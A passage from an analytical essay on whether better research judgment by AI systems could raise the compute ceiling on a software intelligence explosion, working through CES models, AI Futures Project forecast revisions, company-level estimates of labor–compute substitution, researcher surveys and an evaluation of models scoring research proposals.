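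In the December version's median case, AI taste scales with effective compute to the power of about 0.25, so doubling effective compute raises taste by about 19%. Effective compute has to grow about 200-fold to take AI taste from the level of a median researcher to that of a top one. Ideas get harder to find at a rate of β = 0.315, slightly faster than taste improves, so in this case taste alone cannot keep progress accelerating.

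A lab's overall taste is an average across its researchers. AI systems replace any human whose taste is worse than theirs, and everyone else stays. If each replaced researcher then counts at the AI's level, the lab's taste changes like this:

| Taste of the AI system | Average taste of the lab |
|---|---|
| No AI system | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 2.02 |
| 3.7 | 3.70 |

The average without AI is above 1 because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail. An AI system with the taste of a median researcher raises the lab's average by only 12%. Once the AI has better taste than most of the staff, the average rises almost one for one with the AI's taste.

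The model sets upper limits on how good taste can become. The power law is a close approximation in and around the human range, but growth in taste slows as AI approaches the limits. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that these limits usually have little effect on how long it takes to reach superintelligence.

### Revisions during 2026

The group has revised its forecasts several times since. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentioned only minor changes to Kokotajlo's parameters for the period after coding automation and didn't mention taste specifically. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the taste parameters, giving separate estimates for each forecaster, partly in response to a forthcoming evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research, a new AI research organization.

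| Forecaster | Slope of AI taste | Top researcher relative to median | Growth of AI taste, relative to December values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.16 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 1.44 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 1.51 |

The exponent in the last column is proportional to the slope times the logarithm of the top researcher's advantage, because taste grows faster when AI moves up the human scale more quickly and when each step on that scale is worth more. Lifland's two changes together raise the exponent by 16%, from about 0.25 to 0.29, if everything else stays the same. Kokotajlo changed neither estimate because his slope was already the highest and his figure for top researchers was similar to the others'.

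The August version also accounts for the time it takes to train a model. The lab now has to train a new model with a better algorithm before its AI researchers improve, whereas previously the algorithm improved AI taste at once. This delay makes very fast acceleration less likely. It slows the rise in taste, but taste still multiplies throughput in full.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's estimates for Anthropic that by November AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. In the median case, AI taste in September 2026 equaled that of a median researcher. Taste in these simulations was usually higher than in a simpler extrapolation that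 the team made alongside the model.

With the averaging rule and the December parameters, AI at that level would add only about 12% to a lab's taste, so faster coding would have to explain most of a 1.7-fold acceleration. Lifland and colleagues considered whether different parameters or changes to the model could explain the miss, but reached no firm conclusion. The miss does not show whether taste belongs outside the throughput formula, because faster coding, better taste, or a higher compute ceiling than the model assumed could each produce the same acceleration.

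### Who sets the direction

Much of the criticism of the taste term comes from the discussion that followed *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. One commenter, who had talked through the model with its developers, doubted that a lab's taste is the average of its researchers' taste. The commenter argued that the top 0.3% of researchers probably contribute far more than 0.3% of the lab's taste, because they set the direction for everyone else.

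The average gives such people almost no weight. In a lab of 1,000, replacing the best researcher with a median one would lower average taste by about 0.25%. An effect that small would hardly explain why AI companies pay their top researchers so much, yet Kokotajlo and Lifland cite that high pay as evidence that quality matters.

If the best 1% of researchers instead chose all the experiments, the lab's taste under the December distribution would be about 3.1 before any help from AI. AI systems with median taste would add nothing, and systems with a taste of 3.7 would improve the lab's choices only 1.2-fold, compared with 3.4-fold under the averaging rule. The gain within the human range would therefore be much smaller and come later. Beyond that range, each doubling of AI taste would still double research effort.

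A developer replied that the simplest fix would be to replace the mean with another kind of average. The team had planned to do this but ran out of time. A more faithful version would have to give each person and AI system its own budget of experiment compute, and would be considerably more complicated. Separate budgets matter because a lab can act on a top researcher's judgment only by giving that researcher, or people who follow the same plan, a larger share of the compute.

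### Taste far beyond the human range

The same commenter questioned whether taste keeps growing exponentially with standard deviations above the median. At nine standard deviations, the formula gives a taste of about 50 (3.7 cubed). No one has observed a researcher at that level, which is roughly the level the model assumes for its superintelligent AI researcher.

The developers replied that the limits on taste make growth slower than exponential in practice. They also cited a survey of 12 people, whose answers implied that a standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the human range as it is on average between the median and the top. The survey supports the lognormal shape within the human range, but extrapolating three times as far requires other evidence.

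In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave two arguments that AI could have much better research taste than the best humans. One is that human brains have known inefficiencies, so the best human is unlikely to be near the limit. The other is that the distribution of taste appears heavy-tailed, with no sign of leveling off among the best researchers. They speculated that the combined population of a thousand or a million Earths would include someone perhaps ten times as good as today's best, and that AI systems could eventually become at least 1,000 times better than top humans at selecting experiments.

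The later model's distribution fits poorly with the thought experiment about extra Earths. If taste varied as much across humanity as it does in the model, the best person from a million Earths would be about two standard deviations above the best from one Earth, and only 2.2 times as good. A tenfold difference requires either a heavier tail than the lognormal or a much wider spread across humanity than within a lab. The wider spread is plausible, since labs select their researchers and most people could not do AI research at all, but it would make the spread within a lab a poor guide to the value of rare talent.

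The argument from brains doesn't depend on any human distribution. It allows for a large gap, but the amount of effective compute AI would need to cross that gap has to be estimated from the slope.

### People and AI choosing together

One of the developers pointed out that the model also doesn't really represent how human and AI taste complement each other. In the model, a person either chooses experiments or defers to an AI system with better taste. In practice, the two could make different mistakes and so choose better together.

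The correlation example from drug discovery shows how much combining human and AI judgment could add. Suppose a person and an AI system each score ideas, each set of scores has a correlation of 0.6 with true value, and their errors are independent. The average of the two scores has a correlation of about 0.73, so the idea it ranks highest is worth 21% more on average than the top idea by either score alone. By contrast, under the AI Futures Model's rule, an AI system that is only as good as the person it replaces adds nothing.

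The benefit shrinks if the person and the AI share blind spots, as they might if the AI learned from the person's own field. It also shrinks as the AI's judgment becomes much better than the person's, because a much weaker second opinion adds little. Complementarity should therefore matter most while AI taste passes through the human range, and less in the later stages of an explosion. The AI 2027 forecast accounted for the opposite case, in which thousands of copies all make the same mistakes, by multiplying progress by roughly 0.25 to 0.95.

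### When better researchers change the experiments

The throughput formula describes how present-day researchers turn labor and compute into experiments, and the estimates behind it are for human researchers given more chips or more coding help. The commenter suggested that superhuman researchers might also learn to run each experiment with less compute, or coordinate so well that the parallel penalty shrinks. The commenter was unsure whether this would differ from giving them more taste.

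In the AI Futures Model, counting a saving in compute as extra compute gives a different result from counting it as better taste. Suppose researchers learn to run every experiment on a tenth of the compute. If the modeler enters this as ten times the experiment compute, throughput rises 2.5-fold at today's level of coding labor and at most 4.5-fold with unlimited labor, because of the exponent of 0.65. If the modeler enters it as taste, research effort rises tenfold. Using the taste term T to cover savings in compute will therefore overstate their effect, unless the savings avoid the diminishing returns that apply to extra chips. They might avoid them if those diminishing returns come from the difficulty of managing more experiments at once and the new experiments are simply smaller.

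Better coordination helps a lab approach the compute ceiling but doesn't raise it. If AI coders had a parallel exponent of 0.8 instead of 0.5, with the same parameters as before, 10,000 times today's coding labor would raise throughput 6.5-fold instead of 3.9-fold, and the ceiling would stay at 20. A developer agreed that the model should ideally use different penalties for humans and AI systems.

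Lifland notes that a company with vast amounts of labor could also concentrate on questions that need little experiment compute, a possibility the model leaves out. Doing so would raise the weight on labor, α, and therefore the ceiling. Lifland cites this as one of two main reasons to expect faster progress than the model predicts.

These objections make it harder to separate taste from throughput. The commenter also raised the possibility that coding ability and research taste are two ends of one spectrum, from small tasks to large ones. For example, an engineer who decides to test a change on a smaller model is both writing code and choosing an experiment. If most research decisions are like this, getting better at coding would also improve judgment somewhat, and the model would wrongly place part of that gain under the compute ceiling instead of in T.

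## Whether better judgment lifts the ceiling set by compute

The main argument against a software intelligence explosion is that a lab with a fixed stock of chips would soon reach its compute ceiling. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used 0.7, Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing. They argued that, with this value, an acceleration would die out before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson's reply, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, reconstructs the argument as a ceiling of about six times today's pace.

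To conclude that no researchers could exceed this ceiling, however good they were, one has to accept four premises:

- Labor and experiment compute are complements, so σ is below 1.
- Better researchers count only as more labor.
- A fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of useful experiments.
- The CES formula still holds when a lab has thousands of times today's labor for each chip.

Most of the published debate is about whether labor and compute are complements. Even if they are, better researchers raise the ceiling set by compute, unless their quality only multiplies labor.

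### Estimates borrowed from other industries

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. Most of them measure how output responds over a short period, before firms can reorganize, and longer-run estimates tend to find weaker bottlenecks. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms with a new mix of inputs eventually invent production methods that suit it, which would bring ρ back to about 0. For example, a factory that doubles its workforce but not its machines is crowded at first, then rearranges the work. AI researchers who think much faster than people might reorganize a lab in days or weeks.

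A lab also has several routes to better AI, and some, such as improving the tools and instructions around an existing model, need few large experiments. A lab with abundant labor would shift it to whichever route needed the least compute, so the bottleneck argument holds only if compute limits every route.

Davidson points out that economic estimates measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter ones. Estimates based on headcounts don't measure the effect of a researcher learning more from each experiment, so Davidson's point is a better reason to doubt that quality acts only through labor than to expect a higher ρ.

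Davidson also thinks the implied speed ceilings are too low. With an α of 0.5, the borrowed estimates of ρ put the ceiling between 2 and about 100 times today's pace. Davidson considers anything below 10 implausible and anything below 30 somewhat implausible. If α is one third, even the most favorable estimate, a ρ of −0.15, gives a ceiling of only 15.

Davidson's reasons for expecting a higher top speed include smaller experiments, better experimental designs, better ideas for algorithms and stopping runs early. Most of these are ways to learn more from each chip. The ceiling may therefore look too low because Davidson is imagining researchers whose judgment raises it. If better judgment multiplies the yield of experiment compute, a ρ of −0.4 is compatible with a high top speed. Davidson grants that a skeptic could instead accept a low top speed.

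### A ratio that has already changed enormously

The studies behind the borrowed estimates often cover ratios of labor to capital that vary only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change the ratio of labor to compute by many orders of magnitude. AI research has already undergone a change that large in the opposite direction. In a comment on Davidson's post, Greenblatt estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100 million-fold in the 13 years since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, while labor at the frontier had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

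The CES formula shows why this is awkward for the bottleneck argument. Suppose ρ is −0.4 and labor and compute matter equally today. In AlexNet's time, with a thousandth of today's labor and a hundred-millionth of today's compute, 1% more labor would have raised output by only about 0.01%. Greenblatt doubts that labor mattered so little then or that the two inputs happen to be in balance now. If labor and compute were strong complements, AI companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, and it seems clear that they haven't.

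Another commenter replied that the ratio alone proves little, because compute became far cheaper while wages rose. Labs would therefore have bought more compute per researcher unless the two were perfect complements. Estimating σ requires comparing the change in the ratio with the change in relative prices.

Davidson found Greenblatt's argument compelling against the simple formula, but less so against a version that replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. If such an experiment takes 1% of the compute of the largest training run, a lab can run

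E = 100 · (total compute / compute of the largest run).

Training runs have grown along with total compute, so E has changed much less than compute. Davidson guesses that effective labor has grown only about tenfold in a decade, after adjusting for duplicated work and lower average quality. If E stayed constant, the effect of 1% more labor at a ρ of −0.4 would have fallen from about 0.7% to 0.5%, which is easy to believe. This version also explains why companies spend more on compute: they need more to run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

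Greenblatt's comment included a more extreme case in which a single slow researcher named Bob does all AI research. Bob could use the same formula to argue that billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up progress only about fourfold, which is absurd. Davidson replied that Bob could not use even the chips he had, so more chips would be worth almost nothing to him. The formula gives a low ceiling only if neither input is already a severe bottleneck. Davidson thinks neither is a severe bottleneck for AI companies today, because they pay a great deal for both talent and compute.

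### A lab with slower, weaker researchers

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies, each with total compute equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
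| Their quality | Median at a frontier AI company | Usual mix at a frontier AI company | Level of the world's 100 best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers match the best humans and think 50 times as fast. Greenblatt, the post's main author, expects SlowCorp to achieve at most a tenth as much as NormalCorp. If losing that much labor would be so damaging, the argument goes, gaining a similar amount should help about as much. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

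We can use the CES formula to check when this symmetry holds. If we apply Greenblatt's penalties for parallel work and ignore quality, SlowCorp has about 154 times less effective labor than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 162 times more. The table shows the formula's results with α = 0.5.

| ρ | SlowCorp, compared with NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp, compared with NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 times slower | 13 times faster |
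| −0.2 | 23 times slower | 6.8 times faster |
| −0.4 | 37 times slower | 4.2 times faster |

The gain matches the loss only in the Cobb–Douglas case. When labor and compute are complements, a lab loses more from having too little labor than it gains from having plenty. So even if SlowCorp would do badly, the ceiling could still be low, and Greenblatt needs a further reason to expect symmetry.

Greenblatt and Lifland consider this objection and illustrate it with a farm, where losing most of the water ruins the wheat but having 100 times as much hardly helps. They answer that there is no particular reason for returns to fall off at the level of today's human researchers. Aliens with as much computing power as we have, but whose researchers were 50 times slower and no better than our median, could make the same argument. They would conclude that researchers like ours would barely speed up their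 progress, which seems wrong.

In the earlier discussion, Davidson replied to a version of this example that researchers in our world ask for more compute, while the aliens would lack the time to use what they had, which would be evidence that we are closer to the ceiling than they are. But Davidson still called the aliens probably the strongest argument against the version with near-frontier experiments, because extra compute would probably help even them. They could search automatically through many designs, much as evolution produced brains by trial and error with almost no thought.

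A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that labs have adapted to their current mix of people and chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and only a week to use them, so present methods would fail there. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated much more of its experimentation and learned to train models within a day. Greenblatt's comparison may therefore exaggerate the harm from having less labor. AutomatedCorp would have less trouble adapting because its staff would have 50 years to think.

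The three companies' researchers differ in speed, number and quality all at once, so the example cannot show which of these matters most. But under the labor reading, with a ρ of −0.4, AutomatedCorp could never be more than 5.7 times as fast as NormalCorp, however good its researchers were. For AutomatedCorp to be 20 times as fast, its researchers' better judgment would have to multiply output by about 4.8 on top of the gain from their speed and number.

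### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using the comparison of prices and quantities that the history of AI research calls for. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. (The years they list for each company add up to 25.) If each company chooses the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research it wants to do, then

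ln(K / H) = σ · ln(w / r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Each company has its own constant, which removes lasting differences between them. If labor becomes twice as expensive relative to compute, a σ of 0.7 means that compute per employee rises 1.6-fold, and a σ of 2.58 means that it rises sixfold.

This regression produced the estimate of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. The alternative version treats near-frontier experiments as the input, so it adds a term for T, the compute that the company uses to train its released models:

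ln(K / H) = σ · ln(w / r) + (1−σ) · ln T + constant.

When compute is measured in near-frontier experiments, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. This differs from the estimate based on raw compute because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Raw compute became much cheaper, and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could replace labor. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew so much, and companies spent a larger share on them too, as they would if labor could not replace them.

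The weakest part of the data is K. According to a news report, OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company and year. They warn that if the ratio changed a lot, the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because that estimate treats the number of near-frontier experiments as constant. The ratio is also doubtful because Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which leaves about nine times as much for everything else. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change over time could.

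Assuming that K is always T/3 also means that ln(K / H) equals ln T − ln H − ln 3, so ln T appears on both sides of the second regression and only headcount is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies had about 0.1% more employees when labor was 1% more expensive relative to compute. With a σ of 0.7, they would have had 0.7% fewer. The evidence that labor and near-frontier experiments are close to perfect complements is therefore that headcount was not lower when labor was relatively more expensive. Those headcounts also include operations and product staff, because the source does not separate them from researchers.

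Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. For the last row, they used local wages for skilled workers to isolate changes in labor costs that did not come from the companies' own research.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
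| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict labor costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 would make raw compute and labor complements. It is about one standard error below 1, and the estimate for 2020 onward is less than one standard error above 1. The finding that compute and labor are substitutes therefore depends on how one prices compute and which years one includes.

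One argument in the paper favors the near-frontier version. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate falls from 2.58 to −0.10. Errors in the training compute figures enter both sides of the equation and could shift the estimate by themselves, so this evidence is weaker than it appears.

Neither version measures researcher quality. Whitfill and Wu treat labor as uniform. Where they lacked company accounts, they used the pay of a scientist at one fixed level. A σ of zero in their data would mean that companies could not replace near-frontier experiments with more employees, but better employees might still learn more from each experiment.

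### Whether software progress makes experiments cheaper

Davidson disputes the bottleneck argument's further assumption that a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of useful experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can train a model of any given ability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many experiments on such models.

Software progress would then multiply both inputs. Because the CES function has constant returns, research effort would grow in proportion to A, the quality of software, and progress would keep accelerating if λ > β. The same condition applies when labor and compute are substitutes, so it would no longer matter that they were complements.

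The same reasoning applies to estimates that assume no ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill calculate that with a Cobb–Douglas function and two thirds of spending on compute, holding compute fixed cuts the returns to software research to a third. All their estimates then fall below the threshold for an explosion. If better software reduced the compute needed per experiment at the same rate, this reduction in returns would disappear.

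A skeptic can reply that better algorithms never reduce the number of chips a near-frontier experiment needs. They also make the largest training run more capable, and an experiment at 1% of that run's size still takes 1% as many chips. In Whitfill and Wu's formula for the number of near-frontier experiments, E = x · K / T, software efficiency multiplies both K and T, so it cancels out.

Davidson answers that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, because training runs outgrew the supply of compute and the world could run fewer of these experiments. A commenter questions whether this was true of individual companies, since a company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still run 500 experiments at 0.1% of full size with half as much compute as the training run. Davidson suspects that training runs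 grew faster than the labs' total compute, but is not confident.

### When small experiments become more informative

In Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version, research effort is

F(L, x · K / T),

where x, the gain from extrapolating small experiments, plays the role of q in the compute-yield reading. When the size of the largest run stays fixed, doubling x therefore doubles the compute ceiling. Whitfill and Wu say that x does not affect the conditions for an explosion if it is a fixed number, and they give the example of AI systems that extrapolate no better than people. The conditions do change if AI systems become better at it.

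Suppose that x grows in proportion to A^ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. If labor and experiments are complements, research effort eventually grows at the rate of the scarcer input, which is also A^ε. Progress keeps accelerating if

ελ > β.

If x is constant, ε is 0 and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find. When ε is 1, the condition is the same as for substitutes. If λ = 1 and β = 0.3, ε must exceed 0.3, so each tenfold improvement in software must at least double the number of informative experiments a lab can run. Other gains in judgment, such as choosing better questions, could raise the value of each experiment in the same way.

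How far x can rise depends on whether small-scale results carry over to large models. AI researchers in Forethought's interviews gave examples of techniques that work only at large scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have helped GPT-1 or GPT-2. Even a researcher who was very good at reading results couldn't see a technique's value by testing it on a model too weak to benefit from it.

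*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) discusses research by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab. The team found, roughly, that the algorithmic improvements that add most to capabilities at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If this pattern holds, a lab limited to small experiments would miss many of the largest gains, and better judgment could recover only some of them.

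In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one commenter guessed that developers usually confirm a new training algorithm using at least a hundredth of the final run's compute. Greenblatt responded that if results never held beyond that hundredfold increase, past algorithmic progress would be irrelevant to much larger future models. Yet labs still use the transformer, the basic design of most language models, and other methods developed when training runs were far smaller.

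Greenblatt also suggested that a lab could make its largest training run smaller. AutomatedCorp could aim for a run of about 10^25 arithmetic operations, a thousandth of the compute it might otherwise use. In the formula for E, cutting T to a thousandth has the same effect as multiplying x by 1,000. Greenblatt estimated that the lab would lose the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it might soon recover if its research became much faster. But the lab would still need larger experiments if it later wanted to apply what it had learned at full scale.

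### What could limit the yield of experiments

Even if better judgment raises the ceiling, one limit on how far is the smallest scale at which an experiment is still informative. If labs can now learn from experiments at 1% of full size and no one could ever learn from experiments smaller than 0.1%, then x can rise only from 100 to 1,000. With a ρ of −0.4, the compute ceiling would rise from 5.7 to at most 57 times today's pace. The minimum scale probably differs between questions. A small model may be enough to compare two ways of adjusting a network's weights, but not to test a method for long chains of reasoning.

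Experiments also take time, and some have to wait for the results of others. Ho and Whitfill write that infinitely many Alec Radfords could not produce infinite software progress in five minutes. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed said the main constraint on faster progress was how long experiments take to run.

Suppose a discovery takes 20 experiments in a row, each lasting a week. Extra chips cannot shorten those 20 weeks unless they make individual runs faster, and extra labor can only reduce the time between runs. A researcher whose choices cut the sequence to ten experiments would halve the wait. Better judgment can therefore shorten a delay that neither input in the CES function can remove, although some sequences may be impossible to shorten.

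Eth and Davidson expect this limit to loosen as software improves, because more efficient algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. Davidson also sketched a formula in which progress eventually grows only with the logarithm of research inputs, to represent a strong limit on time, but did not find it convincing. Applied to other sciences, the formula would imply that expanding research becomes pointless beyond a certain size, which has never happened.

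There may also be a best possible design for an experiment. For example, suppose that exactly one of 1,000 equally likely explanations for a result is correct, and that each experiment answers one yes-or-no question. The best design rules out half of the remaining explanations each time, so ten experiments are enough. A poor design that rules out a tenth each time would need 66. The better researcher gets 6.6 times as much from each experiment, but no one could improve on ruling out half each time without other information.

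Noise raises the minimum number of experiments. If each answer is correct only 75% of the time, information theory implies that even the best design needs about 53 experiments on average to identify the explanation with near certainty. One of Forethought's interviewees similarly said that noise in experimental data limits how good anyone can become at choosing experiments. But real experiments often produce much more than a yes or no, and a researcher who understands earlier results may be able to rule out most of the explanations before running anything.

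Greenblatt and Lifland see no particular reason to think that today's researchers are close to such limits, but some interviewees expected only small gains because, in their view, competent researchers already choose and design experiments well. Even with a maximum yield, the compute-yield and labor readings would still differ greatly if the best possible judgment were, say, 20 times as good as today's.

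### Measuring the limits directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that we would now learn more from experiments than from further modeling. They suggest giving researchers random compute budgets and recording how much each group improves algorithms, which would test how strongly compute limits progress. They also suggest testing how well algorithms that succeed in small training runs perform in larger ones, which would help measure x, at least for present-day researchers. Their main reservation is that testing an algorithm at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, and few organizations have that much.

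The forum post *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic. It argues that experiments in the next year or two would involve AI systems that cannot yet automate all of AI research, and that returns would diminish even if later systems could sustain an explosion. This is a serious problem for any attempt to observe the feedback loop early. It matters less for experiments on scale, because a lab doesn't need an automated researcher to find out whether small runs predict large ones. To learn whether x rises with researcher quality, the lab could ask people and AI models of different ability to choose the smallest run that would answer a given question, then check their choices at full size.

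## What surveys of researchers and tests of AI models show

Forecasters have asked researchers how much faster their work would go with better colleagues or more compute. Other groups have tested how well AI models judge research ideas and carry out their own research. No lab appears to have published an experiment that varies researcher quality and experiment compute together.

### What better colleagues would be worth

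Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people rather than its median. The median answer was 6.25 times. For research taste, excluding engineering, it was 3.25 times. The two forecasters had guessed an overall figure of 4 before seeing the answers.

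Friends of two forecasters who expect very fast progress may share some of their views. There were also just eight respondents, so even if they were a random sample, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest answer would have only a 93% chance of containing the median view at their companies. And they had to judge a situation no one has seen, since every real company has a mix of abilities and its best people are good at different things.

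The answers also don't cover today's mix of researchers, which a forecast needs as its starting point. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that moving from today's mix to only the best researchers brings half of the full 6.25-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 2.5 (the square root of 6.25). Under the averaging rule in their later model, the same step would bring almost all of the gain, because a lab's average taste is close to that of its median researcher.

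The later survey of 12 people, from the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, compared the worth of a standard deviation of taste near the top with the average between the median and the top. The median estimate of this ratio was 1.01 if "top" means the best of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if it means the best of 100. The model's lognormal distribution implies a ratio of exactly 1. If a top researcher has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, the model's original figure, then someone at the 90th percentile has about 1.7 times the median researcher's taste, and the top researcher has about 2.2 times the taste of someone at the 90th percentile.

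### What more compute would be worth

Kokotajlo and Lifland also used two informal polls about compute. In one, on Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute. Of these, 26% expected a speedup of less than 20%, and 37% expected to go more than twice as fast. The median estimate was therefore a speedup of between 1.2 and 2 times, toward the upper end of that range.

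The other poll, on Slack, had six respondents, all AI safety researchers, and also included a question about a tenth of the compute. The median answers were 1.18 times today's speed with ten times the compute and 0.6 times with a tenth. Answers about the cut ranged from a fivefold slowdown to no effect. One person expected no change for theoretical work and half the speed for empirical work. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspected that people at frontier companies depend more on compute than either group polled, so they lowered the 0.6 to 0.4.

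The two Slack medians are enough to fit both parameters of the CES function. They give a ρ of about −0.58 and a weight on compute of only 0.12, which imply a compute ceiling of about 38 times today's pace. But if the median answer for ten times the compute had been 1.3 instead of 1.18, the ceiling would be about 200 times today's pace. Six people guessing about their own work cannot reliably distinguish 1.18 from 1.3.

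Forethought instead asked its interviewees about labor, in the scenario with 900 times as much labor while compute grows as usual. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the five estimates of the overall pace of AI progress ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. They doubled the mean to get the speedup in software progress, since they attribute about half of current progress to growth in training compute.

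With equal weights on labor and compute, a tenfold speedup from 900 times the labor implies a ρ of about −0.2. Doubling the lowest answer gives a speedup of 3, which implies a ρ of about −0.6. Doubling the highest answer gives a speedup of 40, more than the 30 a Cobb–Douglas function would give, which implies that labor and compute are substitutes. Five people with direct experience of frontier research therefore disagreed about whether labor and compute are complements.

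The same people also estimated separate gains from changes such as debugging experiments in advance, setting better priorities and running smaller experiments. Multiplied together, those gains had a geometric mean of 14, almost three times the direct answer. They may therefore overlap, like the separate gains in the AI 2027 forecast. The survey figure of 3.25 for taste could have the same problem, because it also isolates one part of research.

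### Reading the surveys together

Each survey alone is compatible with all three readings, but together they are more informative. The compute-yield reading treats better judgment like extra chips, so the polls about compute also indicate the most that judgment could add. If unlimited compute would only triple the pace of research, then under this reading so would unlimited judgment. Under the labor reading, the limit is the speedup from unlimited labor.

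The table shows both limits at today's inputs under different assumptions. The Twitter poll row combines an assumed poll median of 1.7 with Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 0.4 for a tenth of the compute.

| Basis for the estimate | Weight on compute | ρ | Largest gain, labor reading | Largest gain, compute-yield reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess about company spending, ρ from manufacturing | 0.67 | −0.4 | 2.8-fold | 16-fold |
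| Equal weights, ρ from manufacturing | 0.50 | −0.4 | 5.7-fold | 5.7-fold |
| Twitter poll and adjusted figure | 0.31 | −0.35 | 30-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Slack poll | 0.12 | −0.58 | 38-fold | 1.3-fold |

A 3.25-fold gain from taste is too large for the labor reading if company spending is a good guide to the importance of compute, and too large for the compute-yield reading if the polls are a better guide. With equal weights, it fits both readings, but the full 6.25-fold gain from better researchers fits neither. The neutral multiplier has no limit and fits every row.

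Companies presumably spend so much on compute because they expect it to produce progress, yet the people polled thought that ten times as much would not help them greatly. This may be partly because their own work used little compute. They may also have imagined receiving the extra chips tomorrow, with no time to plan larger experiments or hire people to run them. For frontier labs, I would trust the spending figures more than the polls, which makes it harder to defend the view that researcher quality multiplies only labor. But the value of ρ in that row comes from manufacturing and could easily be wrong.

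A better survey would repeat the question about all-best and all-median companies for a tenth of today's compute and for ten times as much. Suppose the all-best company's advantage at today's compute is 3.25 times, with equal weights and a ρ of −0.4. The labor reading predicts an advantage of 1.8 times at a tenth of the compute and 6.9 times at ten times the compute. The compute-yield reading predicts 6.9 times and 1.8 times, respectively, and the neutral multiplier predicts 3.25 times in both cases. These differences are large enough that even rough answers could help distinguish the readings.

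METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked more broadly how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. They surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Such an AI would raise both the quality and the amount of labor, so the answers cannot show how much each contributes.

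### Whether AI models can judge a proposal

To measure research taste, Baig, Joren and Benton tested in *TASTE* (2026) whether AI models prefer the same research proposals as experienced AI safety researchers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 prompts. For example, one prompt was about what research would help when defenses score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks after deployment.

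Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read the proposals for each prompt, first alone and then in pairs, discussing their disagreements and revising their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and limited how often any proposal could appear.

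Other researchers scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, just outside the range that guessing would produce on so few pairs. Every other model was within that range, and the lowest chose it about 41% of the time.

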